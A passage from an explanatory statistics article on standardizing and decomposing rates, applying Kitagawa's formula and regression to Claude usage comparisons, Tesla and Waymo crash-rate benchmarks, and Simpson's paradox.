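The largest countries don't have this problem. The sample contains more than 200,000 conversations from the United States and about 70,000 from India, which is plenty for direct standardization by broad occupational group. Anthropic could calculate automation rates for groups such as coding, education and office work in each of the 20 largest countries, then average them using the same weights for every country. If high-usage countries still had lower automation shares, the result would no longer depend on comparing countries through their expected shares. Broad groups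 would adjust less precisely for task mix, so it would make sense to report both versions.

Anthropic has since used another method that could help with the smaller countries. Its March 2026 report compared the success rates of long-standing and newer users with a regression on individual conversations that gave each detailed task its own baseline. Long-standing users had a success rate about 5 points higher overall and about 3 points higher within the same tasks. The same regression could be used to predict automation from the usage index of the user's country. It would compare users in different countries directly on each task they share, and tasks that appear in only one country would drop out of the estimate.

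## Claude Code against chat and Cowork: how much of the autonomy gap is task mix

Decomposition splits a crude gap into the part that standardization would remove and the part it would leave. Anthropic published such a split in its June 2026 Economic Index report, comparing Claude Code with chat and Cowork conversations combined.

A model rated how much each conversation left for Claude to decide, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average was 0.37 points higher for Claude Code than for chat and Cowork. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap (0.25 points) to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest (0.12 points) to a different mix of outputs. Task mix therefore made the overall gap about 50% larger than the gap on similar work, but did not change which product scored higher.

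The categories are types of output, such as explanations, documents or apps. Translations, calculations and short answers had the lowest autonomy, since the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations had the highest, because Claude has to choose among many possibilities. Chat and Cowork produce more explanations than Claude Code does, and only about a sixth of their outputs are code or other technical work.

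Autonomy was higher on Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 output types that Anthropic charted. For scripts and code snippets the gap was 0.53 points, about twice the average gap within output types. For blog posts and articles, people made similar requests, but the median chat or Cowork conversation involved 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session contained a single prompt from a person.

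The number of prompts is only a rough guide to autonomy, however. Someone who writes one long, exact brief may leave Claude less to decide than someone who sends 13 vague suggestions. Some of the single-prompt sessions may also come from software that launches Claude Code automatically.

A gap of 0.37 points is as large as the gap that would result from moving 37 in every 100 conversations up one step on the scale. Averaging the ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. If the steps differ in size, both the total gap and its division into two parts could change.

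### Kitagawa's decomposition

The standard formula for such a split comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. For a single category of task, let mA and mB be its shares of use in products A and B, and let rA and rB be the two products' rates on it. The category contributes mA × rA to A's crude rate and mB × rB to B's. The difference between those contributions is

mB × rB − mA × rA = ½(mA + mB) × (rB − rA) + ½(rA + rB) × (mB − mA)

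Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The terms that combine one product's share with the other's rate appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Adding up all the categories gives

difference in crude rates = sum of (average mix × difference in rates) + sum of (average rate × difference in mix)

For the fictional products A and B, the formula gives the same split as the earlier calculation. With B's figures minus A's, the steps are:

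| | Average mix | Difference in rates | Part from rates | Average rate | Difference in mix | Part from mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick edits | 60% | +5 points | +3.0 | 92.5% | −60 points | −55.5 |
| Large refactors | 40% | +10 points | +4.0 | 45.0% | +60 points | +27.0 |
| Total | | | +7.0 | | | −28.5 |

The two totals add up to B's crude deficit of 21.5 points. The part from rates equals the difference between the products' directly standardized rates, 77% and 70%, because both calculations use the average mix as the standard.

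Only the total mix effect is meaningful by itself. Its division between edits and refactors depends on the baseline chosen for the rates, because one category's share can't fall unless another's rises. If every rate is measured from 74.25%, the average of the two crude rates, edits contribute about −11 points and refactors about −17.5. A different baseline would change this split but leave the total at −28.5.

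Task mix contributes to the autonomy gap only when both the products' shares of each task category and the categories' autonomy rates differ. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for splitting a difference among any number of factors, similarly notes that race may strongly predict whether a person is poor even when a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years.

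### How the weights change the split

Kitagawa's formula uses averages, but an analyst can use one product's figures instead. For A and B, the possible splits include these:

| Mix used to weight the rates | Rates used to weight the mix | Part from rates | Part from mix | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | +7.0 | −28.5 | 0 |
| A's | B's | +5.5 | −27.0 | 0 |
| B's | A's | +8.5 | −30.0 | 0 |
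| A's | A's | +5.5 | −30.0 | +3.0 |

In each of the first three rows, the two parts add up to the whole difference. In the last row, both sets of weights come from A and 3 points are left over. This remainder, called the interaction, arises because B has a larger share of refactors than A and its lead over A is also larger on refactors. The Covid-19 calculation that took both sets of weights from China did not add up for the same reason. Averaging splits the interaction equally between the two parts.

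The choice of weights could matter a good deal for Claude Code. The main text of Anthropic's report gives the two-thirds figure without stating the weights used. Suppose that technical outputs are a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations, as published, and 70% of Claude Code sessions, an invented figure. Suppose also that Claude Code's lead in autonomy is 0.40 points on technical outputs and 0.13 on everything else. These leads are also invented, chosen so that the average mix reproduces the published split.

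| Mix used to weight Claude Code's leads | Part from more delegation | Share of the 0.37-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and Cowork's | 0.18 points | 47% |
| Average of the two | 0.25 points | 67% |
| Claude Code's | 0.32 points | 86% |

On the same data, more delegation would account for between just under half and six sevenths of the gap. The true range may be narrower, but the large gap on scripts suggests that Claude Code's lead is bigger on the work it does most. If so, weighting by Claude Code's own task mix would attribute more of the gap to delegation. That mix is the right one for measuring how differently people treat the work they now bring to Claude Code, while the chat and Cowork mix is right for the work they now bring to chat.

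### The choice of model

The mix of models also differs between the products. Opus, a more capable and expensive model class than Sonnet, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

Kitagawa's formula, applied to models instead of task categories, supports that conclusion. Opus's share of conversations differs by 44 percentage points between the products. For that difference to account for the whole 0.37-point gap, Opus conversations would have to score 0.84 points higher than others within the same product, which is more than twice the gap between the products.

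The gap is 0.26 points for Sonnet alone and 0.25 points after accounting for output mix, but neither figure adjusts for both model and output mix. Making both adjustments would leave about 0.14 points if they removed entirely separate parts of the gap, and about 0.25 if they removed the same part. Some overlap is likely, because people choose Opus more often for coding. In its March report, Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks, compared with 45% of educational ones.

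A regression can account for outputs and models together. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, trace this approach to separate 1973 papers by Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder on wage gaps, such as the gap between men and women. Applied to Claude, an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition would work as follows:

1. Fit one regression for Claude Code and another for chat and Cowork, each predicting autonomy from output type, model and any other recorded characteristics.
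2. Multiply the difference in each characteristic's average by its coefficient, and add up the results. This is the "explained" part of the gap, which corresponds to the part from mix.
3. Attribute the rest to differences in the coefficients and intercepts. This "unexplained" part corresponds to the part from rates.

As in Kitagawa's method, the analyst has to choose whose coefficients to use in the second step. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods overlap only in special circumstances. According to the encyclopedia article *Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, they coincide when the outcome is binary, the characteristics are mutually exclusive categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The coefficients then reproduce each category's rate. The same holds for an average score, so with output type as the only characteristic,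 the regression would add nothing to Kitagawa's formula. Its advantage is that it can handle several characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as prompt length, but the analyst has to assume that it describes their effects correctly.

### What "more delegation" can include

Anthropic attributes two thirds of the gap to delegation, but that share includes every difference within an output type, even differences in the work itself. Suppose short snippets score 2 and long scripts score 3 on every product. If long scripts made up 70% of this category on Claude Code and 17% on chat and Cowork, the gap would be 0.53 points, the published figure, even though people delegated equally on the same kind of work. Treating snippets and scripts as separate output types would then shift that whole gap from delegation to task mix.

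The same report contains evidence that output types cover quite varied work. In chat and Cowork, 44% of plans and strategies were for work, mostly starting a business or planning content, and 49% were personal, typically travel itineraries and workout schedules. Token use also varies within output types. Work conversations that match higher-paid occupations use more tokens (the units of text a model processes), and Anthropic found that output mix explains only about 44% of that relationship. Much of the rest is presumably because the same type of output can require different amounts of work.

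The comparison group also mixes two products, chat and Cowork. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* describes chat as a conversation the user steers turn by turn, and Cowork as delegation, in which the user sets a goal and comes back to a finished result. Cowork may therefore resemble Claude Code more than chat. If Cowork scored the same as Claude Code and made up 10% of the combined group, Claude Code's lead over chat alone would be 0.41 points. If Cowork then grew to 30% of the group, the published gap would fall from 0.37 to 0.29 points, even if people used each of the three products the same way as before.

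Even a perfect set of categories would not show that Claude Code *causes* people to delegate more, because people who already like to delegate may choose it for that reason. Some evidence of this comes from a survey in which Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. The share of sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, and the automation share across all products was 7.3 points lower.

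Women's lower use of Claude Code cannot account for all of the difference in automation between women and men. Even if every Claude Code session were automated and no other session were, a 6.3-point difference in use would change the automation share by only 6.3 points, and a realistic effect would be much smaller. Women probably also delegate less within each product, which is what one would expect if part of the gap between products comes from who uses them. A different split between chat and Cowork could also contribute. Women made up only 12% of the sample, so these estimates are less certain than its size suggests.

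For this survey, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person across chat, Cowork and Claude Code. It could use such data to compare sessions in which the same person used different products to produce the same type of output. This would remove stable differences between users, but a person might still give Claude Code the jobs that need little supervision. Assigning similar jobs to the products at random would remove that difference too.

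### The API against Claude.ai

An earlier comparison, by Appel and colleagues in September 2025, found a larger gap between the API and Claude.ai but did not separate out the part due to task mix. On the API, 77% of transcripts were automated and 12% were augmented. On Claude.ai, the split was nearly even, with 49% automated.

The gap in automation is therefore 28 points, and broad differences in task mix can explain less than half of it. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, while education and library tasks made up 3.6% of API use and 12.3% of Claude.ai use. Appel and colleagues charted eight occupational groups. If everything else is counted as a ninth, about 12% of use would have to move between groups to make the two mixes match. Even if use were always automated in the groups that gained share and never automated in the groups that lost it,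 the mix effect would be about 12 points. With a more realistic difference of 30 points between the groups' automation rates, it would be less than 4 points. Differences in the specific tasks within each group could add to the mix effect.

Appel and colleagues also report that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. If the two products cover largely the same tasks, about half of those tasks must be mostly augmented on Claude.ai and mostly automated on the API. Task mix cannot produce this pattern, because making a task more common does not change its automation rate. The difference must come from how people use each product for the same task, or from differences in the work grouped under a single task label.

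These percentages don't measure how much of the 28-point gap arises within tasks, because they give rare tasks the same weight as common ones. The least-used 80% of tasks accounted for 10.5% of API use and 12.7% of Claude.ai use, so the tasks that switched could in principle make up a small part of the traffic. A switch also counts the same whether the task's automation share rises from 49% to 51% or from 10% to 90%.

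Privacy rules may also exaggerate the contrast. When a type of use was too rare within a task to report, Appel and colleagues counted it as zero. Augmentation was uncommon on the API, so in small tasks it would often have fallen below the reporting threshold, and those tasks would have counted as mainly automated. Anthropic has released the dataset publicly, so outside researchers could apply Kitagawa's formula to the common tasks, where this problem is smallest.

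The 77% figure is now out of date. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that API use was still mostly automated, while augmentation had risen to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. In March, it reported that automation on the API had fallen sharply by February. Claude Code had by then come to supply a large share of the sampled API traffic. A person is often present in Claude Code sessions, so its growing share could have lowered the API's automation rate even if other customers delegated as much as before. Claude Code also splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks, so one long session can count many times.

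## Tesla Autopilot's crash rate and the roads it is used on

Outsiders who want to adjust a company's figures often have no breakdown to work with. From 2018, Tesla reported how far its cars travelled per crash with and without Autopilot, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. It gave a single overall figure for each. A crash rate averages over types of road much as an autonomy rate averages over types of task.

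Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile with or without it. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of Autopilot's apparent advantage came from this freeway use.

### Goodall's adjustment

Tesla counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it took to mean nearly any impact at 12 mph or more. Goodall compared Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas whose active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, were on. In the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot went 1.46 to 2.35 times as far between crashes as those driven manually.

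Tesla did not publish the mix of roads or the crash rate on each type, so Goodall took both from other studies. The mix came from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven largely around Boston. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of the distance on Autopilot and 30% of the distance in manual driving. The crash rates came from a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers crashed 386 times per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 times on other roads, a ratio of 2.01.

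For the first quarter of 2021, when Autopilot's published rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Assume that cars on Autopilot also crash 2.01 times as often off freeways. The overall rate is then the freeway rate × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01), or 1.07 times the freeway rate.
2. Divide 23.9 by 1.07 to get a freeway rate of 22.3, and multiply that by 2.01 to get 44.9 for other roads.
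3. Weight the two rates by the American drivers' own mix, 28% freeway and 72% other roads. The result is 38.6.
4. Do the same for manual driving. Its rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix was already close to the standard.

Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was 51% lower before the adjustment and 22% lower after it. Over all 11 quarters, the averages are:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, active safety on | Autopilot's rate compared with manual |
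|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% lower |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% lower |
| Adjusted for road type and driver age | about 49.5 | about 54.8 | 10% lower |

After adjustment, Autopilot's crash rate was still lower on average, but most of its advantage disappeared. In two of the 11 quarters, the second and fourth of 2019, Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

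The age adjustment is for a different comparison, between Tesla drivers and all licensed American drivers. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found few under 40 and many between 55 and 74, and drivers under 25 crash far more than anyone else. Reweighting Tesla's crash rate to match the ages of all licensed American drivers raises it by about 11%. Goodall applied the same owner ages to driving with and without Autopilot, so the gap between the two stays at 10%. The gap would change if the owners who use Autopilot most were older or younger than the rest.

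The method is closer to indirect than to direct standardization because the only Tesla figure it uses is each group's overall rate. The adjusted rates do share a common road mix, as in direct standardization. The method assumes that one ratio holds for both groups, which makes Autopilot's percentage advantage identical on every road. Only 7% of the distance on Autopilot was off freeways, so the data provide little evidence of how it would have performed there.

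### How much depends on the borrowed ratio

If cars crash *k* times as often off freeways as on them, the adjustment multiplies Autopilot's relative crash rate by

(0.30 + 0.70 × *k*) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × *k*)

Autopilot's published crash rate was 0.57 times the manual rate. The adjusted rates are equal when *k* is about 2.33, which is not far above Goodall's value of 2.01.

Some other plausible ratios are higher and some are lower. The American driving study gives different ratios for crashes of different severity. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that fatal crashes in 50 large US urban areas are 2.3 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, now gives collision counts by road type, which imply a ratio of 3.5 for manual driving in North America in 2025. The last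 column below is a new calculation that puts each ratio into the formula.

| Source of the ratio | Off-freeway rate ÷ freeway rate | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving study, airbag crashes | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Driving study, severe crashes | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Driving study, severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Waymo, fatal crashes | 2.3 | 1% lower |
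| Driving study, all crashes | 3.4 | 30% higher |
| Tesla, manual driving in 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

Goodall's choice is a sensible compromise between using only airbag crashes and using all crashes. Airbag crashes seem to fit Tesla's definition best, but the driving study covers only about 35 million miles, so its airbag rates are based on roughly nine crashes. The ratio for all crashes includes many bumps too minor for Tesla to count.

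Tesla's own ratio has the advantage of being based on Teslas, but it comes from later years and uses a narrower definition of a highway than a 55 mph speed limit. Counting arterials (major through roads) as highways lowers the ratio to 3.2, which would still reverse Goodall's result.

The road mix is uncertain too. In 2025, 46% of manual Tesla mileage was on highways, compared with the 30% that Goodall took from Boston. At 46%, Autopilot's crash rate would be 18% lower than the manual rate using Goodall's ratio, or 14% higher using Tesla's. Road type therefore very likely explains most of the published 43% advantage, but it is unclear which kind of driving was safer. Nobody outside Tesla could calculate a margin of error, because the reports gave neither the number of crashes nor the total mileage.

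Tesla kept publishing these overall figures for years. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it for the third quarter of 2025. That is a ratio of 6.4, up from at most 2.35 in Goodall's data. With Goodall's road mix and a *k* of 3.5, road type would account for a factor of about 2.4, so it could not explain the whole gap. But Tesla changed its categories in 2021, and Goodall could not tell from the new wording how they matched the old ones.

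### Tesla's figures by road type

In November 2025 Tesla began to publish separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD also drives on city streets, but a human driver still has to supervise it. The figures cover North America from January to October 2025 and count "major" collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The evidence for Europe is more detailed.

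| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

FSD's overall collision rate is 61% lower than the rate for manual driving with active safety features. Direct standardization to the manual road mix reduces the difference to 48%. Indirect standardization gives 49%, based on 382 observed FSD collisions against the 753 expected if FSD had the manual rate on each type of road. The difference in road mix therefore accounts for only part of the gap, and FSD has the lower rate on every type of road.

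We can also use these counts to test Goodall's approach. An outsider with only the two overall rates, the two highway shares and the borrowed ratio of 2.01 would calculate an adjusted difference of 56%. Adjusting with Tesla's actual highway and non-highway rates gives 52%, and adjusting for all four road types gives 49%. The borrowed ratio moves the estimate in the right direction but removes less than half of the composition effect.

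EVWire reports counts for Europe that allow the same adjustment. Tesla claimed that FSD was 4.1 times safer than manual driving there, based on 12 FSD collisions in 102 million km. Highways made up 64% of FSD driving but 45% of manual driving. Manual driving over the same distance and mix of roads would be expected to produce about 41 collisions, which lowers the factor to 3.4. Because there were only 12 FSD collisions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.9 to 6.5.

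A change in road mix can also look like a change in the software. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, notes that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. If the collision rate on each road type stayed at its 2025 level, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7%.

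Tesla acknowledges that its figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that drivers choose when to turn FSD on. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that FSD probably gets the easier miles on any given road. For example, the system reportedly turns off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people. Such differences could explain the whole remaining gap only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. Koopman concludes that Tesla's November 2025 report supports no useful conclusion about safety. The later counts show how much broad road type matters but don't resolve the other objections.

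US government data have no highway split that matches Tesla's, so Tesla divided its estimate of the national collision rate into highway and non-highway rates using the proportions from its own manually driven fleet. If other American cars have a different ratio of highway to non-highway collisions, both national benchmarks are wrong. In 2026, Electrek still reported Tesla's overall figures, with no allowance for road type, as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

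### Waymo's reweighted benchmarks

Waymo's researchers have much finer data and adjust the human crash rate. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) divides each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculates the human crash rate on surface streets in each cell, and averages those rates weighted by Waymo's mileage. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo drives, which is the expected rate in indirect standardization.

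This adjustment raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles (38%). The benchmark rose from 4.31 to 4.91 (14%) in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and by 21% in Los Angeles County. Waymo's cars spend a larger share of their time in busy districts where people crash often than other cars do, so the unadjusted comparison understates Waymo's advantage, unlike Tesla's overall figures, which exaggerate Autopilot's.

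The bias can change direction as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the matched benchmark was then below the county average. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the benchmark rose to more than 30% above average after the commercial launch. A fixed county benchmark would have been too lenient at first and too strict later.

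Time of day matters less than location in these data. Matching the hours alone raised San Francisco's benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes. Chen and colleagues could not match place and hour together, because their mileage data by location did not record the time. Waymo matched both for 127 million miles in its 2026 research, and estimated that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. Of those avoided crashes, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

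On its safety page, Waymo reports results for 220.6 million miles through March 2026, using benchmarks matched by location. Its cars had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. In San Francisco, the figures were 0.70 and 7.25, or 90% fewer. If the earlier adjustment of 38% still applies there, the difference without matching would have been about 87%. The gap is so large that matching hardly affects the conclusion. Autopilot's gap was much smaller and the difference in roads was much larger, so the adjustment determined almost the entire result.

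Chen and colleagues point out that conditions can differ within a cell, and that large cells pull the benchmark back toward the county average. But outsiders can check the work because Waymo has published its mileage by cell since late 2024. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, know of no other driverless operator that has done so.

US crash-reporting rules do not require companies to disclose mileage. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators asked the federal regulator to require it, along with road type and operating conditions. Without mileage, researchers can compare the kinds of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but not crash rates.

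### What an outsider can do with an agent's overall rate

Someone comparing AI agents is often in Goodall's position, with one overall rate per product, a rough idea of the task mix, and category rates from other sources. Suppose we know only the overall rates of the fictional products A and B (85.0% and 63.5%) and their shares of quick edits (90% and 30%). Task mix can account for all of A's 21.5-point lead if agents finish quick edits without help at least 36 points more often than refactors, because the shares differ by 0.6 and 0.6 × 36 is about 21.5.

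If VirtusLab's targets of 90% for bounded jobs and 40 to 60% for exploratory ones were measured rates, that difference would be between 30 and 50 points. The composition effect would then be between 18 and 30 points, and the adjusted result would range from A ahead by 3.5 points to B ahead by 8.5. In the full data, B is ahead by 7. The outsider can show that most of A's lead comes from its easier tasks, but cannot say which agent is better. To narrow the range, the outsider needs each product's rate for each type of task, rather than more precise overall rates.

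The range depends on borrowed figures, so the true composition effect can lie outside it if both products differ from the agents those figures came from. Similarly, the ratio from Tesla's 2025 data lies well outside the range that Goodall's 2.01 would suggest.

Road types are also easier to verify than task types. Public authorities classify roads, and the classification doesn't depend on which company's car is on them. Koopman complains that Tesla's definition of "highway" is unclear, but anyone who knows where a car drove can check the label against a map. Coding sessions have no comparable public classification. The vendor usually decides what counts as a refactor and has the only access to the sessions, and it can gain by relabeling them.

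## Claude Code's changing work: when the task mix should not be held fixed

The tasks people bring to a single product also change over time, sometimes because the product has improved. In that case, adjusting for task mix can hide part of the improvement's effect. Claude Code users' work, for example, changed considerably in seven months.

### From fixing code to running it

For its June 2026 study of expertise, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions that roughly 235,000 people ran from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and sorted the session by main purpose into one of nine kinds of work. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code.

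| Kind of work | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analyzing data | about 10% | about 20% |
| Everything else, including building new software | about 43% | about 40% |

Turning October's task mix into April's would require moving at least 17 of every 100 sessions to a different category. If the growing categories had an autonomy rate 20 points above the shrinking ones, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by 3.4 points. The report's main text gives actions per prompt only as an average for the whole period, so readers can't tell how much the actual shift in tasks affected that measure.

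The work within each category changed too. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average value rose by 27%, but it rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. Those three categories cover about two thirds of all sessions, so either the other kinds of work gained much less, or sessions shifted toward lower-value work.

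The typical fix in April was therefore worth about a third more than the typical fix in October. If more valuable fixes are also harder, rates standardized by kind of work would understate any improvement in the agent.

### Regression adjustment

Anthropic used regression to compare expert and novice users. According to Keiding and Clayton, researchers generally relied on standardization until the 1960s, when computers made regression practical for rates as well as continuous measurements. Weighting methods have become more common again since the mid-1990s.

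In its simplest form, a regression comparison of two products looks like this:

predicted autonomy rate = baseline for the task category + product effect

The analyst fits one baseline for each category and a single product effect to all sessions at once. The baselines account for the differences between easy and hard tasks, so the product effect comes only from comparisons within categories.

For the fictional products A and B, this gives B a lead of 6.4 points, compared with 7 points from direct standardization. Both figures are averages of B's 5-point lead on edits and 10-point lead on refactors, but the weights differ. The regression weights each category by

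A's sessions × B's sessions ÷ (A's sessions + B's sessions)

The weights are 225 for edits and 87.5 for refactors, or 72% and 28% of the total. William Cochran proposed weights of the same form in 1954 for averaging differences across several tables.

These weights are small for tasks where either product has few sessions, and zero where one has none, so six test requests could not sway the result as they did in the standardized merge rates for pull requests. But the standard mix then depends on the data rather than on the analyst's choice, and readers rarely see what it is. If the gap between products varies a lot by task, a different mix could give quite a different answer. Yule warned in 1934 that when the ratio between two sets of death rates varies greatly by age, any single comparative figure is "of questionable value".

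Regression can also adjust for many characteristics at once. In the June study, Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Before adjustment, experts had about 12 actions per prompt and novices about five, a gap of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each additional level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions.

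The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 9% is an average step influenced most by the levels with the most sessions. Even so, the characteristics in the regression seem to account for much of the crude gap.

Experts may take on more valuable work *because* they are experts, and valuable work may need more actions. If so, adjusting for task value would remove part of the effect of expertise.

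The same problem affects the comparison of experienced and newer Claude.ai users in Anthropic's March 2026 report, which defines experienced users as those who signed up at least six months earlier.

| Comparison | Experienced users' lead in success rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 points |
| Within the same detailed tasks | about 3 points |
| Also adjusting for model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

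If people learn from experience which jobs Claude does well, the 2 points that disappear when comparing within tasks are part of the benefit of experience. But if early adopters had jobs that suited Claude from the start, those 2 points don't measure learning. The same question applies to model choice, because users can also learn when to switch to a stronger model. The increase from 3 to 4 points shows that extra controls can widen a gap.

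Anthropic considers learning a plausible explanation but cannot rule out that the early adopters were different people to begin with.

### A constructed trend

In this invented example, an agent improves on both kinds of task while its users bring it many more refactors.

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rate on quick edits | 85% | 92% | +7 points |
| Autonomy rate on large refactors | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
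| Refactors as a share of sessions | 10% | 50% | +40 points |
| Crude autonomy rate | 80% | 71% | −9 points |
| Standardized to the earlier mix | 80% | 87.8% | +7.8 points |
| Standardized to the later mix | 60% | 71% | +11 points |

Kitagawa's formula, which averages the two mixes, splits the 9-point fall into a gain of 9.4 points from better rates and a loss of 18.4 points from a harder task mix. A regression puts the gain from better rates at 8.6 points if both periods have the same number of sessions.

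All these adjusted figures show that the agent got better at the same kinds of task. They don't show whether its improvement raised or lowered the share of all sessions it finishes alone, which depends on why people brought it more refactors.

### Confounder or mediator

Suppose a wave of new customers with large, old codebases arrived at the same time as the better agent. They would have brought their refactors to the old agent too, which would have finished 60% of the later sessions alone. The new agent finishes 71%, so the improvement added 11 points. Task mix is a confounder here because it affects the autonomy rate and changed alongside the agent for unrelated reasons, so an analyst should adjust for it.

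Now suppose the customers stayed the same and began handing over refactors only because the agent had become good enough at them. Without the improvement, they would have kept the old task mix and the rate would still be 80%, so the improvement lowered the autonomy rate by 9 points. Task mix is now a mediator because the improvement affects the rate by changing the mix, and adjusting for the mix removes that part of the effect.

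The true effect could easily lie between the two. With the old agent, the crude rate would be 85% minus half a point for each percentage point of refactors. If refactors would have grown to 30% of sessions anyway, the old agent's rate would have been 70%, and the improvement added 1 point. If they would have grown to 28%, the improvement had no net effect on the crude rate. The same table is consistent with any effect from −9 to +11 points, depending on what users would have done with an agent that never improved.

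In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) argues that no statistical test can settle such a question, because opposite conclusions can be correct for identical numbers. In one of his examples, 40 patients take a drug and 40 do not.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 60% | 70% |
| Subgroup 2 | 20% | 30% |
| All patients | 50% | 40% |

If the subgroups are men and women, the separate rows are right. The drug lowers recovery by 10 points, and it looks good overall only because more men took it and men recover more often. But suppose the subgroups are patients with low and high blood pressure *after* treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Then the bottom row is right, provided nothing else distorts the comparison, and the drug raises recovery by 10 points. Comparing patients who ended up with the same blood pressure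 would ignore one of the ways the drug helps. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) also treats the choice between combined and separate tables as a causal question.

Simpson noticed this in 1951. His second example was a pack of cards that a baby had played with, leaving the red cards and the court cards dirtier than the rest. Among the clean cards and among the dirty ones, color appears to be related to whether a card is a court card. The two are unrelated in the whole pack, which gives the sensible answer. Keiding and Clayton draw the lesson that an estimate of a treatment's effect can condition on causes but not on effects.

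Pearl gives a more exact rule, the back-door criterion. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Adjusting for a variable is enough to isolate the effect of a treatment if two conditions hold:

1. The variable is not itself an effect of the treatment.
2. It blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment.

The treatment is the new version of the agent, and the outcome is whether the agent finishes a session alone. In the first scenario, the date determines both which version people use and who the customers are, and the customers determine the tasks. Adjusting for the tasks blocks that path, as long as the new customers don't also supervise the agent differently. In the second scenario, the tasks are an effect of the new version, so the first condition fails.

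When both happen at once, neither the crude comparison nor the adjusted one gives the full effect. The analyst would have to measure what else changed the mix, such as the season or the customers' occupations, and adjust for that rather than for the mix itself.

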